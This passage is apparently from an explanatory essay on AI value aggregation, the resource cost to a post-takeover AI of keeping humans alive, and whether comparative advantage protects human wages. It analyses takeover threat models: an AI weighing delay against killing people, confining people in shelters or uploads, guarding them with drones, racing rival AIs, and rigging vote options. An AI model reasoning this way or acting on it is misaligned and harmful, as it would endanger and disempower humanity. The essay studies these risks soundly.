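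Other work finds similar swings. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.2 favoured a wealthier area over one with public housing 14% of the time, and 48% of the time after a survey cue pointing towards the wealthier area. A matching cue for the public-housing area backfired, cutting that choice from 86% to 67%. Models are also inconsistent about whether to add up welfare at all. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o was given the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several, it answered yes 30% of the time, and 14% of the time nine days later with the same prompt.

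Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether these rankings affect what models do. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. The countries at the top of each model's list were mostly poor, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Bangladesh, while Saudi Arabia was among the bottom three for five of the seven models. These lists alone cannot supply exchange rates, because the top entries all involved saving 60 people and the bottom entries only one.

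The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Each was told that a win would pay for an outcome it had ranked highly, or for one it had ranked low. Judges who could not see the prize preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were simply told to try hard, the judges preferred their work 77% of the time, so the models could have done better.

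This is good evidence that the rankings do not work like human desires. It is weaker evidence about an AI that allocates food or medicine, because that can mean choosing between two groups, which is much closer to the original forced choice than writing a better essay is. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of the cost. The experiments support the claim that several models favour some nationalities when they must choose, though how strongly depends heavily on the model and the question. They are not grounds for thinking that any AI would carry out "ten Americans for one Japanese" as a policy.

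### Proposed ways to settle disagreements

Developers could replace these accidental weights with a deliberate procedure, such as the bargaining rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The AI works out what each group would have without an agreement, then chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the groups' gains over that fallback. The rule works without a common scale for utility, because multiplying one group's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the best option unchanged. It would also protect the ten losers in the earlier case, who could refuse any deal that did not cover their loss of 8.

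The weakness of Nash bargaining is that each side's share depends on its fallback, meaning what it would get without a deal. If the farmers and the townspeople have 100 units to divide and neither would get anything without a deal, each receives 50. If the farmers could make 60 on their own, the AI maximises (x − 60) × (100 − x), where x is the farmers' share, and gives them 80. The townspeople get 20, although their needs have not changed. In an AI-run economy, people who own nothing and whose work nobody needs would have the worst fallbacks, so bargaining would give them the smallest shares even though they would be in the most danger.

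Voting rules do not depend on what people could get elsewhere. In a Borda count, each voter's last choice gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and so on. Every voter counts equally, and anyone can check the total. But adding an option that has no chance of winning can change the result. Suppose three voters prefer the factory to homes and two prefer homes to the factory, so the factory wins by 3 points to 2. Now add farms, which the three voters rank last and the other two rank between homes and the factory. The factory gets 6 points, homes get 7 and farms get 2. Homes now win, although nobody has changed their mind about homes and the factory. An AI that drew up the list of options could add one like this to get the result it wanted.

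Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, a group that is chosen to mirror the population and deliberates before deciding. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7% to 79.6% on questions not used in training. The method can evidently change a model's stated preferences substantially, but the citizens were themselves language models playing characters drawn from US census data, so the model was trained on one AI's guess at what Americans would decide.

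Another approach, known as pluralistic alignment, is to build AI systems that represent several sets of values without merging them. One system might set out the main positions on a question, or separate systems might represent different communities. This preserves minority views. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) warns that reducing a country to its majority's values leaves out everyone who disagrees with them.

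Today's models are poor at such representation. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the values of 47 people varied widely, while those of ten leading models fell into two tight clusters. The models' average was close to the human average, so a test of averages alone would have missed the problem. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found a mismatch even in the average, with most leading models nearest to an extreme edge of the human range, where the most socially approved answers lie. A model's country of origin may not add much variety either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) describes Chinese models that still express American values.

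Instructing models to speak for a particular group has not helped much. *Randomness, Not Representation* describes an attempt to make models answer survey questions as people from 15 countries would. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. With an optimised prompt they were still about twice as far, so answers from people in a different country would typically have been a closer match than the model's. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tested whether models know which countries feel more strongly about a given moral trade-off. Over 864 comparisons between countries, the models' agreement with the human data was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

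Better training might fix this, but even if every group were perfectly represented, the AI would still need a rule for settling their disagreements. In the valley, three representatives could explain exactly what the farmers, workers and townspeople want, and the AI would still not know how to divide the water.

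## What it costs to keep people alive

Keeping forty thousand people alive would take land, power and some of the reservoir's water, however the valley's AI divided that water. Estimates of what it would take to keep all of humanity alive range from most of the world's output to less than a trillionth of an AI's resources. The estimates are mostly similar on what people use, but differ on how much else the AI has and how long sparing people would delay it.

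### Bodies, food, homes and industry

A human body runs on about 100 watts, roughly the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. It gets this energy from just over 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, multiplies this power by 8 billion people to get 0.8 terawatts (trillion watts). That is about 5 millionths of the 170,000 terawatts of sunlight that reaches Earth, and 2 parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's total output.

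People have to take in this energy as food, and farming is a very inefficient way to turn sunlight into food. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), farms covered 4.8 billion hectares in 2023, more than a third of all land. That is about 0.6 hectares per person, of which 0.19 is cropland and the rest pasture. Farmland makes up around 9% of the planet's surface, including the oceans, so its share of the incoming sunlight is very roughly 16,000 terawatts. That is about 20,000 times as much energy as people's bodies use.

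Most of that land is not essential. Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) reports that livestock takes up 80% of farmland but supplies 17% of the world's calories and 38% of its protein, while the crops people eat directly take up 16% of the land. At those yields, crops on about a fifth of today's farmland could supply everyone's calories, and crops on about a quarter could supply everyone's protein. An AI might also make food in factories. If a tenth of the electricity used were converted into food energy, feeding everyone would take 8 terawatts. That is well over twice the world's present electricity consumption, but making food this way would free nearly all the farmland.

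Homes need much less land than food does. Cities, towns, villages and roads cover about 1% of habitable land, according to the World Economic Forum's *50% of all land in the world is used to produce food* (2019).

Industry, transport and heating use far more energy than people's bodies do. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules. This averages 19 terawatts, or about 2,400 watts per person, 24 times what a body uses. Two-thirds of it is lost as heat, so better machines could provide the same goods and services with much less. An electric car, for example, needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. No real machine could eliminate all of this waste, but even if an AI did, people would still need about 6 terawatts to live as they do now.

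Keeping humanity alive takes somewhere between 0.8 and 19 terawatts. The lower figure omits necessities such as tractors and water pumps, and the higher one includes non-essentials such as holiday flights. At the same rates per person, the valley's forty thousand residents need between 4 and 95 megawatts, plus 24,000 hectares of farmland at the world average.

Today's AI systems use very little energy compared with people. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 for all purposes, including AI. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, and human bodies alone use more than 14 times as much. It is also only 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours of world electricity consumption given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects data centres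 to use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. If an AI took over the economy in the next few years, nearly all the energy and more than a third of the land would therefore already be used to support people. If the AI wanted to expand quickly, supporting people would be the largest use of resources it could cut.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

The share is very different for an AI that has expanded beyond Earth. Such an AI might build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. To keep Earth as it is, the AI would have to leave a gap in the swarm for the sunlight that now falls on the planet.

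Yudkowsky puts this light at about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. Simple geometry gives the same answer. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,400 kilometres, on an imaginary sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres. The disc's area is πr² and the sphere's is 4πd², so Earth's share is

(r ÷ 2d)² = (6,400 ÷ 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That is one part in 2.2 billion, the figure in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (The page also gives the share as 0.0000045%, a misprint that makes it a hundred times too large.)

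The sunlight that reaches Earth carries over 200,000 times the energy human bodies need and about 9,000 times what today's economy uses. Keeping the living planet, with its plants, oceans and climate, therefore takes much more energy than keeping only the people on it. An AI that wanted only to keep people alive could block the Sun and supply them with power from its own collectors. People who assume that a tiny concern for humanity would save Earth are relying on the AI to choose the option that uses more energy.

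Leaving a gap would also take some engineering. Collectors inside Earth's orbit would circle the Sun faster than Earth does, so a gap in an ordinary swarm would not stay lined up with the planet. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which could overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. If Anyone Builds It says these problems are solvable with effort. Yudkowsky expects that an AI with no interest in people would not make even this small effort.

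### Why lost time may cost more than energy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, both think that the larger drawback to an AI of keeping people alive would be delay. An AI that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so preserving that habitat means expanding more slowly, at least for a while.

The reason is partly physical. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, describe the balance with the equation

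(S ÷ 4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴.

S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, A is the share of it the planet reflects, and Q is the waste heat from technology per square metre. On the other side, T is the surface temperature, τ measures how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere, and σ is a physical constant. If Q rises, T rises until the planet radiates as much heat as it receives.

Today Q is about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from human additions to the greenhouse effect. The equation implies that Earth would warm by 10°C if Q reached about 35 watts, which corresponds to around 18,000 terawatts, or about 900 times present energy use. Balbi and Lingam calculate that energy growth of 1% a year could make a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. An AI-run economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the 10°C mark in just under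 ten years.

The real limit may be somewhat lower, because the model is simple and gave less warming than a detailed climate simulation in the same test (0.36°C against 0.44 to 0.54°C). Solar power would raise the limit, since most of the light a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. In the same model, a panel that reflects 10% of sunlight, on a planet that reflects 30%, adds at least 0.22 units of heat for each unit it captures.

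The 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* treats waste heat as the hardest physical limit on a machine economy that stays on Earth. This limit would eventually push growth into space, where sunlight and minerals are more plentiful. An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to keep its industry here below the limit while it expanded elsewhere.

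A simple model turns such a restriction into a delay. Suppose an AI reinvests all its output, so that its industry doubles at regular intervals, and it gives up a share u of that industry for people's sake. It then falls behind by

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − u)).

If the AI gives up half its industry, it loses one doubling time. If seven-eighths of its industry is on Earth and has to stop, it loses three. When industry doubles every month, those delays are one and three months. The formula also covers upkeep that stays constant while the economy grows, with u as its share at the start. If people take 4% of the economy at first and never take more in absolute terms, they set the AI back by 6% of a doubling time, or about three weeks if the economy doubles every year. Even if they took 90%, the AI would lose only 3.3 doubling times. A large early loss can therefore become a small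 one if growth is fast and the AI is willing to wait.

Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI by closer to a month than a year. He added that people who expect an extremely sudden explosion in AI abilities should think in hours or days. The formula shows why faster growth shortens the delay, but his figure remains a guess because the formula doesn't give the doubling time or the amount of industry an AI would have to hold back.

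### The delay as a share of the universe

For a patient AI that wants to spread through the universe, the main loss from waiting is that cosmic expansion eventually carries distant galaxies beyond the reach of anything sent from here. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region we could still affect contains about 20 billion galaxies and shrinks in volume by about one part in 5 billion each year, a loss of roughly three galaxies. A million-year delay would shrink the region by only 0.02%. The calculation assumes that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the leading cosmological model predicts.

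In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under one billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Ord's figures support this, since a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion and a year's delay one part in 5 billion. An AI would therefore have to wait five years to lose one billionth. Christiano's estimate is also consistent with Greenblatt's. He put the extra resources an AI could gain by killing everyone at between one billionth and one trillionth.

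Greenblatt also ranks the ways of sparing people by cost:

- Preserving Earth is the most expensive. He still thinks it would probably cost less than a billionth of resources, and he has suggested a delay of less than three years, probably less than one.
- Moving people into shelters costs less, because the AI could then boil the oceans and strip the land. It could expand at full speed until it had the industry to build the shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then carry on.
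- Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running the scans as software, might cost only about a trillionth. By Ord's figures, that allows a delay of less than two days.

The estimate for uploads is the least certain. Scanning 8 billion brains in two days would require an enormous number of scanners, and nobody has yet scanned a human brain in enough detail to run it. Greenblatt was less definite in a later discussion, saying that physical survival might cost anywhere from about the same as uploading to a thousand times more, since an AI would have to round people up in either case. A reader suggested that it would be cheaper still to store the scans and run them only if somebody offered to pay for them.

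The options that use fewer resources also give people less. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would reject it on reflection, and people in an underground shelter on a ruined planet might not think they had been spared much. An AI could satisfy a weak preference for human survival while destroying nearly everything that makes survival worthwhile.

Critics of these estimates object that a billionth of the universe is still a great deal. A month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, whose starlight would power all human bodies ten trillion trillion times over. The critics are right about the amounts, which confirm that a patient AI would lose far more by delay than by supplying people with food and power. By Ord's figures, thousands of stars pass out of reach every second, so such an AI would lose less by giving people a whole star to live on than by delaying for a second.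 But a loss that is large in absolute terms need not outweigh a concern for people that is also large in absolute terms, so the AI would have to compare the two in the same units.

### When people cost much more

These shares are very small when the AI can reach the stars, doesn't mind waiting, and has no serious rivals. If any one of these conditions fails, they can be far larger.

An early AI limited to Earth would have to give up a much larger share of its resources to feed people than one that could reach other galaxies. An essay on bargaining with a misaligned AI uses this point to dispute the idea that people could live well on 0.01% of the world's resources. It says that housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh, with about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take about 5% of all land, and that people now use nearly all the raw materials the world produces. The land figure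 overstates the space needed for housing, because Bangladesh's density counts its farms as well as its towns. Energy use is stronger evidence for the essay's argument, since 0.01% of the world's current energy use is 1.9 gigawatts, which would power the bodies of 19 million people and leave nothing for growing their food.

Energy use would have to grow to about 420 times today's level before 0.01% of it could power everyone's bodies. For 0.01% to support today's living standards, energy use would have to reach 10,000 times today's level, slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach these levels in about nine and thirteen years. During that time, an AI's savings from removing people would be far from negligible, but the AI would also be most likely to need their work.

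An impatient AI would lose more by keeping people alive than a patient one would, even if it can leave Earth. Economists describe impatience with a discount factor, which is the value an agent places on a gain one period from now as a fraction of the value it places on the same gain today. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would value a gain next year at 90% of the same gain today. If its whole expansion were delayed by a month, it would lose about 0.9% of the value of everything it expected to gain, around 500 million times the share that a perfectly patient AI would lose.

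Greenblatt treats an AI as impatient if a month's delay reduces the value it places on an outcome by much more than one part in a million. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.9999 meets this definition, though it would look patient by human standards. It would place almost no value on galaxies it could reach only after billions of years, so the size of those galaxies would not make the resources needed to keep people alive seem small by comparison. But Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would also have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal with people.

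Rivalry between AIs can also make protecting people a larger sacrifice. Suppose two equally strong AIs both double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. When it resumes, its rival is twice its size, so it has a third of their combined resources instead of half. This is a large loss for the AI that paused, even though the two together lose almost nothing in the long run. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover, because going a few days faster could be worth far more to one AI than to all of them together.

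### The cost of guarding people

Living people can also resist, so an AI's cost of keeping them alive includes the cost of preventing resistance. The main danger to the AI is that they might build a rival AI. Some writers argue that killing people would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent this, since the monitoring would have to succeed every time.

Shulman replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, in the form of small drones that watched and restrained people and controlled their computers. He said the guards would not need much energy compared with people's metabolic needs, and could also help run the human settlements. This holds if the guards' brains are as efficient as human brains, which use about 20 watts each. Five guards would then need 100 watts, the same as the person they were guarding. Together, all people and their guards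 would need 1.6 terawatts, less than a tenth of today's energy supply.

The guards would use far more energy with hardware like today's. If each guard needed a kilowatt, five for every person would use 40 terawatts, about twice the world's present energy supply. Guarding could therefore be the largest part of upkeep for an early AI, even if it later became trivial. An early AI might use less energy by guarding only the few people able to do serious damage, but it would need to know who they were.

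One critic doubted that guards could contain people for the immense time life might last, because somebody might eventually work out how to build an AI in their head or find a hiding place the drones had missed. The critic also thought it hard to compare the resources needed to guard people with those needed to kill them, since both might be tiny. Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems plausible for an AI that already controls a star, but it offers little reassurance if a much weaker AI has to decide what to do with people first.

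### Upkeep shares as the economy grows

The table compares three levels of provision with the power an AI might have at each stage. The second row assumes that machines capture 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, which would give about a million watts for every person alive. The figures for the Sun, the galaxy and the reachable universe come from Ord.

The shares cover only energy. For a patient AI that hoped to reach billions of galaxies, a month's delay would add a loss of one part in 60 billion, which is far larger than anything in the last row.

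| Stage | Power available | Human bodies (0.8 terawatts) | Today's living standards (19 terawatts) | All of Earth's sunlight (170,000 terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economy in 2025 | 19 terawatts | 1 part in 24 | Nearly all | More than the total |
| 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 8,500 terawatts | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 450 | More than the total |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 170,000 terawatts | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in 9,000 | All |
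| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 1 in 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 in 2 × 10¹³ | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| All the stars in the galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 1 in 5 × 10²⁵ | 1 in 2 × 10²⁴ | 1 in 2 × 10²⁰ |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts | 1 in 5 × 10³⁴ | 1 in 2 × 10³³ | 1 in 2 × 10²⁹ |

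## Comparative advantage and the subsistence wage

People can pay for their own upkeep if their work earns enough. Economists have a strong argument that people could keep selling their work however good AI becomes, even if it is better than they are at everything.

The argument rests on comparative advantage, the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than a trading partner. A person can have a comparative advantage in one job even if the partner is better at every job, because the advantage depends on what each side gives up to do the work.

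### How both sides gain from trade

Yudkowsky thinks comparative advantage offers people little protection from AI, but he gives a clear example of it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total without trade | Total with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
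| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hotdog it makes. It therefore makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, and trades 15 of the hotdogs for 30 buns. Freedonia spends 8 hours making those buns instead of 9 hours making the 15 hotdogs itself, and Sylvania spends 15 hours making the hotdogs instead of 20 hours making the buns.

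The size of Freedonia's lead makes no difference. If Freedonia became 100 times faster at making both goods, a hotdog would still take it as long as 2.25 buns, so it would still gain by buying hotdogs from Sylvania at 2 buns each. Uneven progress would help Sylvania even more. If Freedonia became 100 times faster at hotdogs alone, Sylvania could switch to making buns, each of which would take Freedonia as long as 44 hotdogs. An hour of Sylvanian work makes either one hotdog or 1.5 buns, and those buns could then buy up to 67 hotdogs.

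### Scarce computing power

The economics writer Noah Smith applied this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that computing power would still be limited, as Freedonia's hours are, and that people do not use any of it when they work.

In his example, one gigaflop of computing power (a billion operations a second) can produce $1,000 of value in an hour by acting as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it as a doctor would give up $1,000. With the AI as engineer and the human as doctor, the two produce $2,200. The human therefore gets the medical job, even though the AI is five times as productive at it.

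Readers often told Smith that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He answered that a society with far more computing power would also be far richer and would find more valuable uses for that power, so the opportunity cost of using AI for routine jobs would keep rising. He suggested that if income per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

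Smith calls this outcome possible but not guaranteed. When reposting the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that the outcome depends on limits that constrain AI but not people. Chip-making may be one such limit. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making computing expensive.

Energy and land are different because people need them too. Smith accepts that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He cites as a precedent the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He also mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which growing cash crops is thought to have worsened. He now favours legal limits on the energy and land that data centres can use.

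He also expects that most governments would step in before people starved. That is reasonable if people own the AI and control the government, as his argument assumes, but people could not rely on it in the valley, where the AI is accountable to no one.

### What the trade example leaves out

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold under strong AI. The hotdog example shows which of those assumptions matter.

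The argument from comparative advantage assumes that the Sylvanians survive whatever they earn. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) explain in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that trade theorists take each country's workers as given and work out how best to use them, usually without considering whether they are worth the cost of keeping. Comparative advantage guarantees Sylvania something to sell, but not at a price its workers can live on. Freedonia will never pay more than 2.25 buns for a hotdog, so a Sylvanian who makes ten hotdogs in a ten-hour day can earn at most 22.5 buns. If a day's food and shelter cost the equivalent of 30 buns, those earnings do not cover them.

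Competition for land makes this worse. Suppose Freedonia could produce 10 buns a day on a certain field. It would pay at most 10 buns a day in rent, so a Sylvanian earning 22.5 could outbid it. If Freedonia then learned to produce 1,000 buns a day there, it could offer far more rent than any Sylvanian could earn. The Sylvanians would have nowhere to live, even though they would be as good at making hotdogs as before and would still have a comparative advantage in them.

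The example also assumes that Freedonia can't take what Sylvania has. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Sylvania's land would save it more than that, after subtracting the hours needed to seize it, Freedonia gains more by seizing the land than by trading. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas, where the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than Native American land.

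Better terms for Sylvania would make seizure even more tempting. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, points out that when one country is much larger than the other, the larger country makes both goods, and its own costs set the price. A hotdog would then sell for 2.25 buns. Trading would save Sylvania 6 hours and 40 minutes instead of 5 hours. Freedonia would save nothing, so it would lose nothing by ending the trade.

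Smith's version is also weak because people can copy machine workers. Copying a trained AI onto spare hardware takes minutes, whereas raising and training another human doctor takes decades. Smith's human doctor keeps the job because a gigaflop is worth $2,000 an hour elsewhere. Suppose firms keep adding computing power until another gigaflop is worth only $50 an hour in its best remaining use. If five human appointments do as much good as one with the AI, each human appointment saves a fifth of a gigaflop for an hour, so the doctor can charge at most $10.

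Smith would reply that valuable new uses for computing will keep the price well above $50. Chips are hard to make, so he may be right for a long time. But this is a forecast about supply and demand, and it could be wrong even if the theory of comparative advantage is correct.

### When work no longer covers upkeep

Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant when the machines that replace it cost less than human subsistence. People might still find work, but they could not live on the pay.

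Under strong redundancy, machines can do every economically valuable task for less than it costs to keep a person alive. Under weak redundancy, some jobs still need people, but so many people compete for them that the market wage falls below subsistence. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs a worker to switch on the machines each morning but has little use for anyone else. Human labour is essential there, but its marginal product is below subsistence.

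They also estimate how long strong redundancy might take to arrive. The cost of a machine that can do a job sets a ceiling on what people can earn from that job. If the cost halves every two years, then

years until redundancy = 2 × log₂(machine cost ÷ subsistence cost).

If a machine's cost halves every two years, one that costs $1 billion at first needs about 20 halvings, or 40 years, to fall to a subsistence cost of $1,000. One that costs $1 million at first needs about 10 halvings, or 20 years. The high cost of using AI for the hardest jobs may therefore protect workers for decades, but only if it falls no faster than this.

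The calculation holds subsistence at $1,000, although better machines would probably make food and housing cheaper too. A falling wage does not make people redundant if the cost of living falls just as fast. Korinek and Juelfs expect wages to fall faster than the cost of living if machines keep improving relative to people at turning energy and raw materials into goods.

They reject the idea that an economy must keep paying wages so that someone can buy its products. Machines could produce goods for other machines, with server farms replacing agricultural ones. People could also buy what they need with income from rent, dividends or state benefits.

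More generous benefits could even end weak redundancy by letting some people stop looking for work, which would raise the marginal product of those who remain. But someone would have to pay for the benefits, and in an AI-run economy the AI might control most of the income.

### Restrepo's ceiling on pay

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, modelled an economy in which computers can do any job, given enough computing power. He divided work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or growing food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy grows.

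AI eventually takes a part in all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people cannot keep up with a growing economy. This is why the AI and the people do not divide the work between them as Freedonia and Sylvania do. If people alone produced the energy, for example, its supply would soon hold everything else back. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only while hiring them is cheaper than using computers. In either kind of work,

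highest possible wage = A × C.

Here A is the output that one more unit of computing power would produce, and C is the computing power needed to do the most demanding work the person can do.

Suppose a unit of computing power produces 4 units of output a year, and replacing one of the valley's mechanics takes 10 units of computing power. The mechanic's pay can reach 40, twice the upkeep of 20. If the AI adds computers until its output has grown a thousandfold, the limit is still 40. If better software then reduces the computing power needed from 10 units to 4, the limit drops to 16, which is below upkeep, and the mechanic is redundant by Korinek and Juelfs's definition. Restrepo assumes that C eventually stops falling, but nothing in his model ensures that it stops while pay still covers upkeep.

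Restrepo also assumes competition, so workers receive the full value of what they add. An AI that pays the mechanic 40 gains nothing, since it could use 40 units' worth of computing power instead. If it were the valley's only employer, it could pay little more than 20 and gain nearly 20 a year. High pay is good for the mechanic, but the AI has a reason to keep the mechanic only if the work is worth more than what the AI has to provide in return.

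The ceiling limits labour's share of income too. If H is the computing power that would replace all human work and Q is the computing power that machines have, labour's share can be no larger than H ÷ (Q + H). Restrepo uses estimates of between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second for one human brain. For 8 billion people, H is then between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. (Fortune's account of the model, Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, mistakenly gives 10¹⁸ as the total for all human brains.)

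Restrepo puts the capacity of today's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, less than a thousandth of the lower total for people. That capacity would have to double 13 times to match the lower total and 23 times to match the higher one. He also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make labour's share less than one part in 10²⁶. The brain figures are only a rough guide, because software might do a job with much more or much less computing than a brain uses. But even if they were wrong by a factor of a million, labour's share would still end up close to zero.

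### A smaller share and a smaller wage

Wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 of them. If output grows to 1,000 and labour's share drops to 10%, workers receive 100 units, two-thirds more than before. If the share drops to 3% instead, they receive 30, half as much as before. Total pay rises only if output grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. By Smith's figures, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, although labour's share of US income was lower by the end of that period.

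A falling wage can also remain well above subsistence. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes how, before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew until land ran short and competition pushed pay down to subsistence. Industrialisation raised average pay to about 20 times that level. At today's cost of living, the average wage could therefore fall by 95% before it became too low to survive on. The many people who earn far less than average would reach that point much sooner.

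Restrepo argues that total pay would be higher after full automation than in an economy without any AI. He imagines sending a small group of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they produced before AI existed. If this were more than they were adding to the AI economy, sending them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must be adding, and earning, at least as much as before.

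The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone that also needed land or energy would have to compete for them with the AI economy, and its workers might not be able to afford them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that the total of wages and rents would still rise. That rise would benefit people who own land, but tenants could end up poorer.

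*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a published reply to Restrepo, calls the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose in the move from partial to full automation. Wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to stop workers from being paid what their work adds to output.

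Thompson and colleagues, however, doubt that computing power will grow as quickly as Restrepo assumes. They cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for decades in some of those jobs, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Workers do best when AI is far better than they are at some tasks but other tasks still require people. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives the example of corn, which costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Free corn would make the chips only 2.5% cheaper, because most of the price covers transport, packaging and shops, which still need people. Machines have reduced farming from at least 80% of US employment in the 18th century to less than 2%, while real income per worker has grown about 25-fold.

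AI Frontiers warns that an AI only slightly better than people would be worse for them than a much better one. It would take their jobs without making goods much cheaper, and a large share of spending would go to the machines.

A single essential task that machines could never do would be enough to preserve labour's share in some models. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the formula

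output = A × (mental work)^(1 − β) × (physical work)^β,

where A stands for the general level of technology and β for the importance of physical work. If computers take over the mental work and people remain essential for the physical work, labour's share settles at β. With β at 0.3, workers would always receive 30% of output, and their pay would grow as fast as the economy. The result depends on the task being impossible to automate at any price. If it is merely expensive, Restrepo's ceiling applies.

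Good wages during the transition are therefore weak evidence about what follows. In the main scenarios Korinek and Suh model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages first rise as automation spreads, because labour is still scarce compared with capital such as machines and buildings. Once automation passes a certain threshold, labour is no longer scarce and wages fall sharply, with little sign of the coming fall in the wage figures just before the threshold.

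### What happened to America's horses

Horses show what can happen to a worker with a comparative advantage. The number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*) and had fallen below 3.4 million by 1958 (Csorba 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, US Department of Agriculture). Horses were as strong as ever, but tractors and lorries could do most of their work at lower cost.

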